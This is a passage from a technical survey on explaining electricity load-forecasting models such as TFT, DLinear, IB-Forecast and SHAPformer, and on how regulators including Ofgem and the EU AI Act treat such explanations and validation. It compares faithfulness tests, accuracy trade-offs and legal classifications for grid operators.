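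A ranking of inputs can change after retraining and still be faithful. If the original model relies on temperature and the retrained model relies on solar irradiance, a faithful ranking has to change. The change is a fault in the ranking only if the two models behave the same way. The operator can check this with a simple sensitivity analysis, changing each input slightly in both models and comparing how the forecasts respond.

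For a stricter test, the operator adds a second copy of the temperature forecast under a new name and retrains the model with several seeds. The forecasts should stay about as accurate as before, since the copy contains no new information. But the equations for variable selection showed that the training data don't determine how the two copies share their weight. If the combined weight stays near its old value while the split varies from seed to seed, the operator should interpret only the total. If the total also changes a lot, the chart depends on how many columns the database happens to have.

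The decoy in the planted-event test is a near-duplicate, and it lowered the score even of PatchDecomp, whose contributions are exact, from 0.900 to 0.815. Zheng and colleagues attributed this drop to the forecaster using the decoy. IB-Forecast resisted the decoy only with the right penalty on the information it let through. With a weaker penalty, its score fell to between 0.09 and 0.36, far below the score from guessing, because it selected the decoy instead of the pulse. Here too, an explanation that points to the decoy can be faithful if the model uses the decoy.

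The operator can use the same trained models to compare the weights with permutation importance, a post-hoc measure of how much the error rises when the values of one input are shuffled across the test set. The operator ranks the inputs by this rise and computes the Spearman correlation with the ranking by weight. Correlated inputs are a problem for both measures. If the model has two copies of the temperature forecast, shuffling one may barely raise the error because the model still has the other, so both copies may look unimportant. The operator therefore has to shuffle related inputs together and compare the result with the sum of their weights.

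### One score for each input

All of these tests assume that a good explanation consists of one score for each input or time step. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* challenges this assumption.

This July 2026 paper starts from the fact that variables in a time series often act through other variables. For example, cold weather raises the heating load, and a model may forecast tomorrow's load from yesterday's load alone. Temperature then affects the forecast only through yesterday's load, and a single score for temperature cannot show that the effect is indirect.

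The paper works this out for a series with two past values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the second partly follows from the first: $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \text{noise}$. One model forecasts $\beta x_2$, ignoring $x_1$, and another forecasts $\beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$. Suppose a method scores $x_1$ by how far the expected forecast moves when one learns only $x_1$. With $\delta = 0.5$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -2$, raising $x_1$ by 1 raises $x_2$ by 0.5 on average. The first model's forecast then rises by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the second's falls by 1, since $2 \times 0.5 - 2 = -1$. Both changes are the same size, so $x_1$ gets the same score in both models, although the first never uses it.

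The proof covers methods that evaluate one input in isolation, but the paper extends its conclusion to SHAP in general. The paper's own experiment contradicts part of that extension. A common version of SHAP correctly gave $x_1$ a score of exactly 0 in the model that does not use it and 0.42 in the model that does. Whether SHAP scores $x_1$ correctly depends on how it fills in the missing inputs.

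In the paper's second example, $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. One model again forecasts $\beta x_2$, and the other adds the term $\gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$, which is always zero on the example's data, so the two models give identical forecasts there. SHAP and the gradient methods give $x_1$ a score above zero in the second model, and the paper counts this as an error. A grid operator might disagree, because if a faulty sensor breaks the relationship between $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second model will respond to $x_1$ and the first will not, which is useful to know in advance.

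The paper's own criterion also handles this example poorly. It credits an input only if the forecast still depends on it once all the other inputs are fixed. When $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, fixing either value fixes the other, so both inputs score zero, although together they determine the whole forecast. This is another form of the problem with duplicate inputs.

The paper proposes replacing single scores with a table that has an entry for every combination of input series, forecast series, past time step and forecast step. An operator who uses four input series over the past 168 hours to forecast only hourly load for the next 24 hours would need 16,128 entries. The paper acknowledges that people cannot read such a table directly, and it leaves open how to compute entries that meet its conditions. The table would also record only direct effects on the forecast, so it would show that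 temperature has no direct effect but omit its indirect effect through yesterday's load.

*TempShap* (2026) computes a separate Shapley value for each combination of input, past step and forecast step, because a single score per input does not show when in the look-back window the input acts or how its influence changes over the forecast horizon.

TFT's weights provide some of this detail. Each input has its own selection weight at each past hour, but that weight is the same for every hour of the forecast. The attention weights vary by forecast hour, but each one applies to all the inputs at a past hour together. Multiplying the two therefore does not show how the relative importance of the inputs at a past hour changes across the forecast. If load has twice the selection weight of temperature at 18:00 yesterday, the product is twice as large for load at every hour of tomorrow's forecast,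 even if the model uses that temperature only to forecast the evening.

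## Forecasting models built so that their explanations hold

TFT's weights can mislead because data also reach the forecast by routes that the weights do not control, such as the LSTM and the shortcut around attention. Several newer forecasters close off some of these routes, but they are less accurate, give less detail or take longer to train.

### Forecasts that add up from readable parts

DLinear, the model that *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) introduced, is the simplest case. It smooths the look-back window with a moving average to get a trend and subtracts the trend from the data to get a remainder. It then multiplies each of the two by its own matrix of learned weights and adds the results. If $x$ holds the past values, $A$ is the moving average, and $W_T$ and $W_R$ are the two matrices, the forecast (apart from a constant) is

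$$\hat{y} = W_T A x + W_R (x - Ax) = \bigl[W_R + (W_T - W_R)A\bigr]\,x$$

Both steps are linear, which *EMForecaster* (2025) describes as unique among neural networks. The whole model therefore reduces to one weight for each pair of a past hour and a forecast hour, or 168 × 24 = 4,032 weights for the grid operator.

In an invented example, the load forecast for noon tomorrow is 0.6 times the load at noon today plus 0.4 times the load at noon a week earlier. With loads of 10 GW and 9 GW, the two terms are 6.0 GW and 3.6 GW, and the forecast is 9.6 GW. If a faulty meter recorded today's load 1 GW too high, an operator can calculate from the coefficient that the forecast is exactly 0.6 GW too high, which can't be done from an attention weight.

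The weights can also show what the model has learned overall. On hourly road-traffic data, DLinear gave the latest hour a high weight when the forecast was a whole number of days ahead, and a higher one when it was a whole number of weeks ahead. The charts of these weights look smooth partly because the researchers started training with equal weights instead of random ones, to get a clear pattern. As with TFT's duplicated inputs, the data barely determine how weight is divided among similar neighbouring hours, so the starting weights still affect the result.

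DLinear applies the same weights every day, so it cannot give the previous day's load less weight when forecasting a Sunday than when forecasting a Tuesday. The standard version also forecasts each series only from its own past, so it cannot use a temperature forecast or a holiday flag.

The interpretable form of *N-BEATS* (2019) divides up the forecast instead of the input. One stack of layers can produce only smooth trend curves, and another only repeating seasonal curves. The forecast is the sum of their outputs. For one hourly series, scaled to values near 1, the first forecast was 0.972314, with 0.972589 from the trend stack and −0.000275 from the seasonal stack. Over the first 14 hours, the seasonal output stayed within 0.0004 of zero, while the actual series moved between 0.954 and 1.000. An operator could see from the two outputs that the model was forecasting a slow rise with almost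 no daily pattern.

This decomposition shows what makes up the forecast, but not which past hours made the trend rise. Each stack is a neural network that computes its curve from the whole window. An exact sum also doesn't make the parts meaningful. The two stacks in the generic form of N-BEATS add up just as exactly (0.972964 − 0.001014 = 0.971950), but their shapes are unrestricted, so the two numbers have no particular interpretation.

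*Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) added a third part to N-BEATS for outside inputs and tested the extended model, NBEATSx, on electricity prices. An operator could then see how much of a forecast came from inputs such as expected demand. NBEATSx was almost 20% more accurate than N-BEATS.

Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026), in *PatchDecomp*, trace the forecast back to stretches of input. Their model works in four steps:

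1. It standardises each series and cuts it into patches, for example of one day.
2. It turns each patch into a vector separately, so that no patch contains information from another.
3. A single attention layer computes a weighted sum of these vectors for each stretch of the forecast.
4. A linear layer turns the sum into forecast values, and the model restores the original scale.

Because everything after the attention weights is linear, the result splits exactly into one signed contribution per patch. With one week of history, the grid operator's four inputs would form 28 past patches and three future ones, each with a contribution curve across the next day. In an example from the Belgian electricity market, the largest contributions came from the previous day's prices and the next day's forecasts of demand and generation.

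The contributions add up exactly to the forecast, but they do not show how much the forecast would change if a patch were missing. In a simplified case, two patches each have an attention weight of 0.5, and their values are 4 and 2, so they contribute 2 and 1 to a forecast of 3. Without the first patch, all the attention goes to the second and the forecast becomes 2, a fall of only 1 although the first patch contributed 2. This may partly explain why PatchDecomp did poorly in the deletion tests of Zheng and colleagues. Because PatchDecomp adds static inputs to the vector of every patch, it also gives no contributions for them.

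Tomioka and Yoshimura trained PatchDecomp and TFT five times each on five electricity markets. PatchDecomp highlighted roughly the same patches every time. TFT spread its importance more thinly, and in some markets the pattern changed considerably from run to run.

### IB-Forecast and its hard gates

IB-Forecast, the model of Zheng and colleagues, limits what the forecast can depend on. It first removes whatever is routine about the window. For each series, it subtracts the window's mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and subtracts a learned seasonal profile $Q$, such as the typical daily load curve:

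$$D = \frac{X-\mu}{\sigma} - Q$$

The remainder, $D$, is the deviation from the usual pattern. Suppose the mean load is 8 GW, the standard deviation is 1 GW and the profile at 18:00 is 1.2. The usual pattern then gives 9.2 GW at 18:00. If the actual load was 9.7 GW, the deviation is 0.5.

The model cuts the deviations into patches, 12 time steps long in the main tests. A small Transformer, the gate network, computes a probability $g_p$ for each patch $p$, and a hard gate opens if the probability exceeds one half:

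$$m_p = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g_p > 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Another network $f$, the readout, forecasts the future deviations from the open patches only, and the model then adds back the routine part, with $Q'$ as the seasonal profile for the forecast hours:

$$\hat{D} = f(m\odot D), \qquad \hat{Y} = \sigma\,(\hat{D}+Q') + \mu$$

A closed gate sets the deviation to zero, which amounts to assuming that the load followed its usual pattern. In the example, this has the same effect as a load of 9.2 GW at 18:00. The usual pattern is a more sensible replacement for missing data than a load of zero or a flat line.

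Hard gates are either open or closed, so they can't be adjusted in the small steps by which a network learns. IB-Forecast therefore uses the hard gates to compute the forecast but a smooth approximation of them to compute the training updates. It also adds random noise to the gates during training. Besides the forecasting error, the training loss includes a penalty if the average gate probability departs from a chosen budget, here 20%, and smaller terms that favour closed gates and unbroken stretches of open ones.

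With this budget, the model opened 13.9% of the patches on ETTh1, 16.8% on ETTm1 and 20.4% on Weather. An ETTh1 window has 56 patches, eight for each of seven series, so about eight were open on average. An engineer can look through eight patches, but hardly through TFT's hundreds of weights.

To test the hard gates, Zheng and colleagues replaced them with soft ones on ETTh1. The fidelity score from their deletion tests fell from 0.96 to 0.62. A soft gate of 0.05 still passes a twentieth of a patch's deviation, and the readout can multiply that by 20. Keeping only the highest-ranked patches therefore moved the forecast much further than with hard gates (0.249 against 0.071 on the sufficiency measure).

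The version with soft gates had a slightly lower forecasting error, 0.378 against 0.388, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the version with the worse explanations. The same kind of leak is possible in TFT, because its gates and softmax shares are also soft. However, the 0.62 figure was not measured on TFT, whose published weights come from a softmax over variables and time steps.

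### The condition on IB-Forecast's guarantee

The equations guarantee that data in closed patches cannot affect the forecast once the level, scale, seasonal profile and choice of patches are fixed, so this needs no test. But some of these four things depend on all the data in the window, including data in closed patches.

The mean and standard deviation come from the whole window, including the closed patches. If the load in a closed 12-hour patch of a 96-hour window were 0.8 GW higher, the mean would rise by 0.1 GW, and adding the mean back would raise every hour of the forecast by the same amount. The scale and the deviations in the open patches would also change, which could offset part of the rise but would not necessarily cancel it. Zheng and colleagues kept the mean and standard deviation at their original values in their deletion tests, so the high fidelity scores do not measure this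 effect.

The gate network also computes each gate from all the patches. An unusually low load on Monday could therefore open Wednesday's gate while Monday's stays closed. The chart would then highlight Wednesday without showing that Monday was the reason. The holiday flag in TFT can have a similar indirect influence through the selection weights.

A more practical limitation for a grid operator is how little the model can use inputs other than past load. The readout processes each series separately, so past temperatures can affect the load forecast only by changing which load patches open. On data sets with many series, the gate network can also run within each series, and then past temperatures have no effect on the load forecast. The model takes no future inputs apart from the position in the seasonal cycle, so it cannot use tomorrow's holiday flag or temperature forecast. It would need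 considerable extension before it could replace TFT in a control room.

The mask has no signs or units, so it shows that the model used Tuesday evening's load, but not whether that load raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much.

### SHAPformer and training with hidden inputs

SHAPformer is a Transformer that Hertel and colleagues designed to be explained with SHAP. SHAP requires forecasts made with some inputs missing, and SHAPformer learns to make them during training.

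For the TransnetBW data, the team divided the inputs into 13 groups: the load on each of the past seven days, the hour, the day of the week, the month, the holiday flag, temperature and precipitation. In every training example, each group had a 50% chance of being hidden. The trained model can forecast from any combination of groups.

SHAPformer hides a group of inputs by setting the attention scores of their vectors to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, their weights become exactly zero. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, hiding the second vector changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.88, 0 and 0.12. The model hides inputs such as temperature in a layer that combines the variables of each hour. It hides past load in the layers that combine hours, and blocks all 24 hours of the day. It has no recurrent layer that could carry the hidden data to other hours. The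 explanation comes from how the forecast changes when a group is hidden.

Thirteen groups have 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, few enough to compute all of them. The SHAP values are then exact in the sense that calculating them requires no random sample of orders and no filler data from other days. Each group has a separate value for each of the 168 forecast hours.

On the TransnetBW load, Hertel and colleagues measured the following:

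| Model and explanation | Typical error (MW) | Training (hours) | One explanation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT with its own weights | 390.8 | 1.84 | 0.03 |
| Transformer with permutation SHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 484.34 |
| Transformer with grouped SHAP | 263.1 | 0.26 | 3.54 |
| SHAPformer | 265.9 | 3.46 | 0.60 |

SHAPformer produced explanations about 800 times as fast as permutation SHAP, the standard sampling method, applied to every input value separately. Most of that gain comes from grouping the input values. Grouping alone made the explanations of the plain Transformer 137 times faster, and SHAPformer was about six times as fast as that. An operator who already has a good Transformer could therefore get an explanation in under four seconds without a new model. SHAPformer's other advantage is that it needs no sampled data, which can be unrealistic.

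The errors of SHAPformer and the plain Transformer differed by 2.8 MW, much less than the variation of 9 to 10 MW between training runs of each model. SHAPformer took three and a half hours to train, 13 times as long as the plain Transformer, because it has to learn to forecast from thousands of combinations of inputs instead of one, and each training example includes only about half of the data. That training time is manageable for an operator that retrains once a month.

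Grouping loses detail. If the load at 18:00 yesterday raised the forecast by 300 MW and the load at 03:00 lowered it by 300 MW, yesterday's load gets a SHAP value of zero. The temperature group contains both last week's temperatures and next week's forecast, so its value does not show which of the two mattered. Hiding a past day's load also hides that day's weather and calendar data. Hertel and colleagues assume this makes no difference, since those data serve mainly to put the load in context. Finer groups would help, but each additional group doubles the number of combinations. Splitting each past day into two halves would raise that number from 8,192 to about a million.

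SHAPformer handles overlapping inputs better than TFT. Because any input may be hidden during training, the model learns to forecast from whichever of two related inputs remains, and SHAP divides the credit between them. TFT splits importance between duplicate inputs arbitrarily. Over five training runs on the load data, the importance shares of TFT's inputs had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for SHAPformer. SHAP values for the plain Transformer varied even less, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.75 points, so hiding inputs during training did not itself make the explanations more stable.

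The signed values can also reveal unexpected effects. In a forecast for late December, the holiday flag raised the predicted load on ordinary working days, apparently because the model had learned to treat low load as normal for that time of year and working days as the exception.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The linear model DLinear matched or beat Transformer forecasters on standard benchmarks, an early challenge to many practitioners' assumption that a model has to give up accuracy to become explainable. According to *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026), FITS, a later linear model, matched a leading Transformer while using only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of the usual number for Transformers.

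Zheng and colleagues compared models with and without built-in explanations on five data sets. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over four horizons, for three of the data sets and for all five together:

| Model | Built-in explanation | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | Weather | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TQNet | no | 0.441 | 0.378 | 0.242 | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | yes | 0.438 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
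| CycleNet | no | 0.457 | 0.388 | 0.243 | 0.347 |
| PatchTST | no | 0.469 | 0.387 | 0.259 | 0.356 |
| PatchDecomp | yes | 0.456 | 0.399 | 0.253 | 0.358 |
| iTransformer | no | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.258 | 0.358 |
| DLinear | yes | 0.456 | 0.559 | 0.265 | 0.407 |
| TFT | yes | 0.581 | 0.448 | 0.275 | 0.420 |

The models with built-in explanations include the second most accurate and the two least accurate, so such explanations do not generally reduce accuracy. TFT came last, but it is also the oldest neural design in the table, and its error cannot be attributed to its weights.

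The ranking depends on the setup. Zheng and colleagues used a window of 96 time steps. Tomioka and Yoshimura used 512 and found that DLinear beat their own model on ETTm1 (0.333 against 0.569 at a horizon of 192 steps). These benchmarks also lack the weather forecasts and calendars that a grid operator uses. On the electricity prices, where the models had such inputs, TFT had a lower squared error than PatchDecomp in three of five markets.

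Comparing a model with an unrestricted version of itself shows more clearly how the restriction affects accuracy. On ETTh1, ETTm1 and Weather, limiting IB-Forecast to its selected patches raised the squared error by at most 3.5% over the same model with all its input. SHAPformer can be compared with a plain Transformer that has the same architecture but was trained with no inputs hidden. SHAPformer's error was 1% higher than the Transformer's on the TransnetBW load and 8% lower on German electricity prices. Hiding inputs during training may have kept SHAPformer from relying too heavily on patterns specific to the training years.

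Some restrictions do make forecasts much less accurate. On road-traffic data with 862 series, IB-Forecast's error was 9% higher than TQNet's. On the artificial data with planted pulses, its error was nearly twice PatchDecomp's (0.30 against 0.16), because the useful information was in a few patches and each one the model missed raised the error sharply. Linear regression, which is as easy to read as DLinear, had a typical error of 554 MW on the TransnetBW load, more than double SHAPformer's. An operator therefore has good reason to reject a linear model on that data, but these results don't justify choosing an unexplained Transformer over SHAPformer.

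### Explaining large pretrained models

Operators can increasingly use a large pretrained model instead of training their own. They cannot build an explanation into such a model, so they need a method that explains it from outside. Grouped SHAP is practical if the model accepts missing inputs, as Chronos-2 does. Hertel and colleagues hid distant history by shortening the input window, marked more recent load as missing, and left out weather or holiday data.

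Chronos-2's average day-ahead error was 156 MW, close to the 150 MW of a Transformer trained on almost nine years of local data. A second pretrained model, TabPFN-TS, had an average error of 163 MW, but it needs more than five seconds for a single forecast, and explaining one took 367 seconds instead of five.

The explanations also showed that two models with similar errors relied on different inputs. TabPFN-TS used the holiday flag to lower its forecasts for Sundays, whereas Chronos-2 mostly inferred the weekly pattern from past load. An error in the flag would probably reduce the accuracy of Sunday forecasts more for TabPFN-TS than for Chronos-2.

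Sparse autoencoders offer explanations in terms of patterns instead of inputs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each piece of data with a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then reconstructs the data from them. An entry might represent a sudden rise in level or a daily rhythm, but training does not guarantee that it has a clear meaning.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) apply this to a forecaster's input series without needing access to the forecaster's internal layers. They train the autoencoder so that the forecaster gives nearly the same forecast for the reconstructed series as for the original. To explain a forecast, they switch off the relevant entries, reconstruct the series without them and measure the squared change in the forecast. For a PatchTST forecaster on ETTh1, the change was 2.12, compared with 1.90 for the best of the other methods.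 The score does not correct for how much of the series the method removes, so a larger change does not necessarily mean a more accurate explanation.

TimeSAE held up fairly well under distribution shift. When Oublal and colleagues trained it on one transformer station and applied it to another, the score barely fell, from 2.12 to 2.09. Its agreement with reference explanations, where 1 is perfect, dropped from 0.74 to 0.64. They also proved that TimeSAE ranks the effects of different patterns correctly if its approximation errors are small enough, but an operator would still have to check that condition for the model in use.

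Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, placed sparse autoencoders inside an earlier Chronos model with 710 million parameters. Switching off a single entry in an autoencoder's dictionary increased the forecasting error in all 392 tests. The largest increases occurred in the middle layers, where many entries responded to sudden changes in level. Mishra concluded that the model relies more on detecting such changes than on recognising repeating patterns.

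The result is open to doubt. In the longest series of tests, on the last layer of the model's encoder, switching off any one of 200 entries raised the error by almost the same amount (2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03). Entries with different roles should have different effects. The increase more likely came from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which replaces the model's own signals in every test. In a shorter series on that layer, switching off 64 entries together even reduced the error, from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra could label only 17% of the entries, so an operator who asked for the reasons behind a forecast would mostly get unlabelled patterns.

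## Why regulators and operators ask for explanations before adoption

Regulators and grid operators ask for explanations of load forecasts for several reasons, even though a control room can act on a forecast without knowing how the model computed it. For some purposes they need a faithful account of individual forecasts, but for others they need good records or accurate error figures, which an explanation can't replace.

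### The reasons they give

The first reason is accountability. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, warns in the second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), that AI in decisions about interlinked infrastructure could cause power outages if companies manage it badly. A company that breaches its licence cannot use the AI as an excuse or pass its accountability on to a supplier. Suppose a demand forecast is 1.5 GW too low, so the grid operator holds too little reserve and has to cut off customers. The regulator will want to know whether the operator should have distrusted the forecast. An explanation would help if it showed that the model had ignored the temperature forecast, but so would a record of the model's errors on earlier cold days.

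ERCOT, the company that runs the Texas grid, serves more than 27 million customers. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, by two ERCOT managers (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), lists five requirements for the company's grid applications: they must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. It also lists reasons for them, starting with "Keeping the Lights On" and including regulatory compliance, legal disputes and financial implications. The paper does not match requirements to reasons, so it is unclear whether ERCOT wants interpretable models mainly to prevent outages or to defend its decisions afterwards.

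Operators also need to be able to challenge a forecast. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises a February 2026 workshop where an energy company tested a planned use of AI against the regulator's guidance. Participants said that engineers need to see the system's rationale, its confidence and the remaining uncertainty, and that operators need the authority and skill to challenge its output. Ofgem did not adopt these views as policy. The system they discussed used generative AI to sort old equipment records and fill in missing ones, which is quite different from forecasting. The case for explaining each output is stronger for these records than for load forecasts, because a wrong forecast comes to light within a day or so, while an invented record of a buried cable may never be checked.

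A third use of explanations is finding faults before deployment. A model may use an input that cannot physically affect the load, such as a meter's serial number that happens to correlate with the region. Its test error may still be low, because the same correlation holds in the test data. The fault appears only when the operator replaces the meters. A faithful explanation could reveal it earlier.

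For later audits, Ofgem advises companies to keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, in proportion to the risk. Where necessary, the records should be detailed enough for others to review the inputs and check the processing. For a forecaster, this would mean storing the inputs, the forecast and the exact version of the model. With these, an auditor can rerun the model months later with a different temperature input or compute new SHAP values, neither of which is possible with only a saved attention chart.

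Forecasts also influence who gets paid. If the model predicts a high evening peak in one district, the operator may pay battery owners there to supply power, while owners elsewhere receive nothing. Ofgem notes that AI in grid management can affect how companies buy and distribute flexible energy. It believes companies have a duty to be transparent about such adjustments, and it wants the AI's influence to be explainable in proportion to the risk. For pricing and trading, it also recommends an audit trail showing that the company tested the system for breaches of competition law.

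ERCOT's example concerns large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can reduce their demand when prices rise or the grid is under stress. ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast these loads. Tirupati and Fu expect explanations to show how weather, time of day, prices and grid conditions affect the loads. They think this would improve the forecasts, make markets more efficient and persuade more consumers to take part, but they give no measurements to support these claims.

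An explanation of a model shows how the model uses its inputs, which may differ from what drives consumers' demand. Prices and temperatures often rise together in a Texas summer, so a model could attribute a fall in demand to the heat when consumers were reacting to the price. A faithful explanation of that model would repeat the mistake. To find out what drives demand, ERCOT would need other evidence, such as how these consumers respond to high prices on mild days.

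### What Ofgem asks of forecasts

In its advice on forecasting, including forecasts of electricity use, Ofgem asks companies to provide "clear explanations of the underlying methodology and factors influencing predictions". How much they need to explain depends on the risk, but Ofgem sets no thresholds and prescribes no method. A forecast that determines tonight's reserve presumably needs more explanation than one that helps to schedule next year's maintenance.

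It also recommends comparing AI models with traditional ones, and combining several models to help explain the AI's output. A grid operator could run a linear regression alongside TFT. If the regression forecasts 9.1 GW for tomorrow evening and TFT forecasts 9.8 GW, an engineer can read the regression's coefficients and look for what else TFT might have picked up. The comparison shows which forecasts need attention, but it doesn't explain TFT's forecast. It would also raise many false alarms, since linear regression's typical error on the TransnetBW load was more than half a gigawatt.

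Ofgem describes a black box as a system where it is not possible to "understand and quantify" how it produces its output. By this definition, TFT could well be a black box, because its variable selection and attention weights don't quantify how the inputs produce the forecast. Ofgem does not rule out such systems, but it advises companies to assess the risks, test the system, check its output against reliable data or expert knowledge where necessary, and then decide whether they can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that a black box can malfunction while appearing to work normally, so companies may need extra checks to detect this.

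All of this is voluntary good practice. British companies are bound by their licence conditions and by general laws, such as those on competition and data protection. A company therefore breaks no rule merely by using a forecasting model without an explanation, but it is still responsible if the model causes it to break one.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main rules on interpretability cover only high-risk systems. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers, which develop or supply the systems, must include instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

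These instructions must state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could change it. They must also describe any changes the provider has planned, which could include regular retraining. They must describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable", so the Act does not clearly require every provider to build in an explanation.

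What Article 13 requires also depends on what "interpret" means. An operator can interpret a 0.9 quantile of 10 GW correctly by knowing that the load should exceed 10 GW about one time in ten, without knowing why the model produced that figure. Article 13 could be read as requiring only this kind of understanding, at least for a forecast whose meaning is this clear. A stricter reading would be that nobody can use a forecast appropriately without some idea of what it is based on.

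Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Text quoted by activeMind.legal adds that they must be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available, override it, and stop the system. These abilities are required only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". A forecasting model that shows its weights would provide one tool for interpreting its output, but the weights do not help an operator judge when the model is likely to fail.

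The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them, but the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms that this right excludes critical infrastructure. A household that loses power after a bad load forecast therefore cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the grid operator. The exclusion fits the Commission's concern about opaque systems, which is that people may be unable to find out whether a system treated them unfairly. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the examples of a job applicant and a person applying for public benefits.

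The high-risk rules for infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. Providers that follow these standards can presume that they comply with the Act. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Providers therefore have no standard yet that specifies what kind of explanation would satisfy Article 13.

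### Why most load forecasts fall outside

In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers AI systems that serve as safety components. A safety component is a part whose function is to protect health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. In May 2026 the Commission proposed how to apply this in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarises the draft as three conditions that must all hold:

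1. The system must be intended as a safety component.
2. It must help to manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. The organisation using it must be one that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

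| AI system | Class | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy demand forecasts for optimising the grid | not high-risk | other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Grid imbalance forecasts under human supervision | not high-risk | no direct link between the system and potential harm |
| Warnings of a coming outage, sent to the control centre | not high-risk | one precaution among several |
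| Predictions of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | high-risk | safety component in the supply of water |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data, to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | high-risk | supports critical functions |

A TFT could make both the imbalance forecast and the sewage forecast, using the same kinds of weights. The two systems differ in their purpose and in how directly they protect people or property.

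The Commission's line between high-risk and other systems is not always easy to follow. It accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but considers the link too indirect to make the forecaster a part whose failure endangers people. Its two examples of anomaly detection are even harder to reconcile. It classes a system that supports decisions about grid stability as high-risk, but not a similar one whose findings a human operator checks.

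A demand forecast could also be included if the operator used it to disconnect customers automatically to keep transformers from burning out. The Commission leaves demand forecasts out because other systems handle safety, and that reason would no longer apply.

The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it less likely that ordinary load forecasting will become high-risk. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or efficiency. Much therefore depends on how the provider describes the product.

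The guidelines are not final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December, the Commission's page on critical infrastructure still referred to the draft. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

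The AI Act mandates transparency and human supervision for high-risk systems once the rules apply, but under the draft guidelines a load forecast for planning would not be high-risk. People who work on energy forecasting often describe the law as stricter than this. In AlphaGalileo's press release *Explainable AI for Energy Systems*, Benjamin Schäfer, one of the developers of the load and price forecasting model SHAPformer, called transparency and human supervision crucial in the energy sector and added that the AI Act "actually mandates them". A grid operator may have good reasons to want SHAPformer's explanations, but it should not assume that the Act requires them.

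McCann FitzGerald notes that a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. But public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

### The argument for validation first

The main argument against demanding explanations is that an operator needs to know how wrong a forecast may be, and an explanation does not provide this. *A Test and Validation Framework for Grid Data Analytics* (Kok, van den Brom and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this argument, although the framework it proposes for testing grid software includes explanations. Its developers work at the Dutch metrology institute VSL, Delft University of Technology and the Dutch network company Alliander. They presented a draft of the framework in June 2026 at a workshop of CIRED, a conference on electricity distribution.

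Their main example is congestion forecasting, which predicts whether the load at a point in the grid will exceed what the equipment can carry. Their model forecasts the next day in steps of 15 minutes from two weeks of past data, about ten weather variables, typical consumption profiles and electricity prices. The framework has ten parts:

- the quality of the input data
- whether new inputs resemble the training data
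- the preparation of the training data
- explainability
- the choice of error measures
- past performance under different conditions
- the uncertainty of the forecast
- worst-case performance
- tests on simulated data
- sound software development.

Explainability is only one of the ten, and some of the others deal with faults that an explanation would probably miss. The preparation of training data is one example. Operators act to prevent the overloads they expect, so those overloads never appear in the records. A model trained on those records may learn that the load always stays below the limit and stop predicting overloads, possibly until equipment fails. An importance chart for this model might still look sensible, with past load and temperature at the top. Kok and colleagues' remedy is to estimate what the load would have been without the operator's action and train the model on that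 estimate.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem. If the forecast wind speed is higher than anything in the training data, local wind farms may produce a great deal of power or shut down for safety, and the model's training provides no basis for predicting which. The operator needs a warning that the input is outside the range of the training data, which a large weight on wind speed would not provide.

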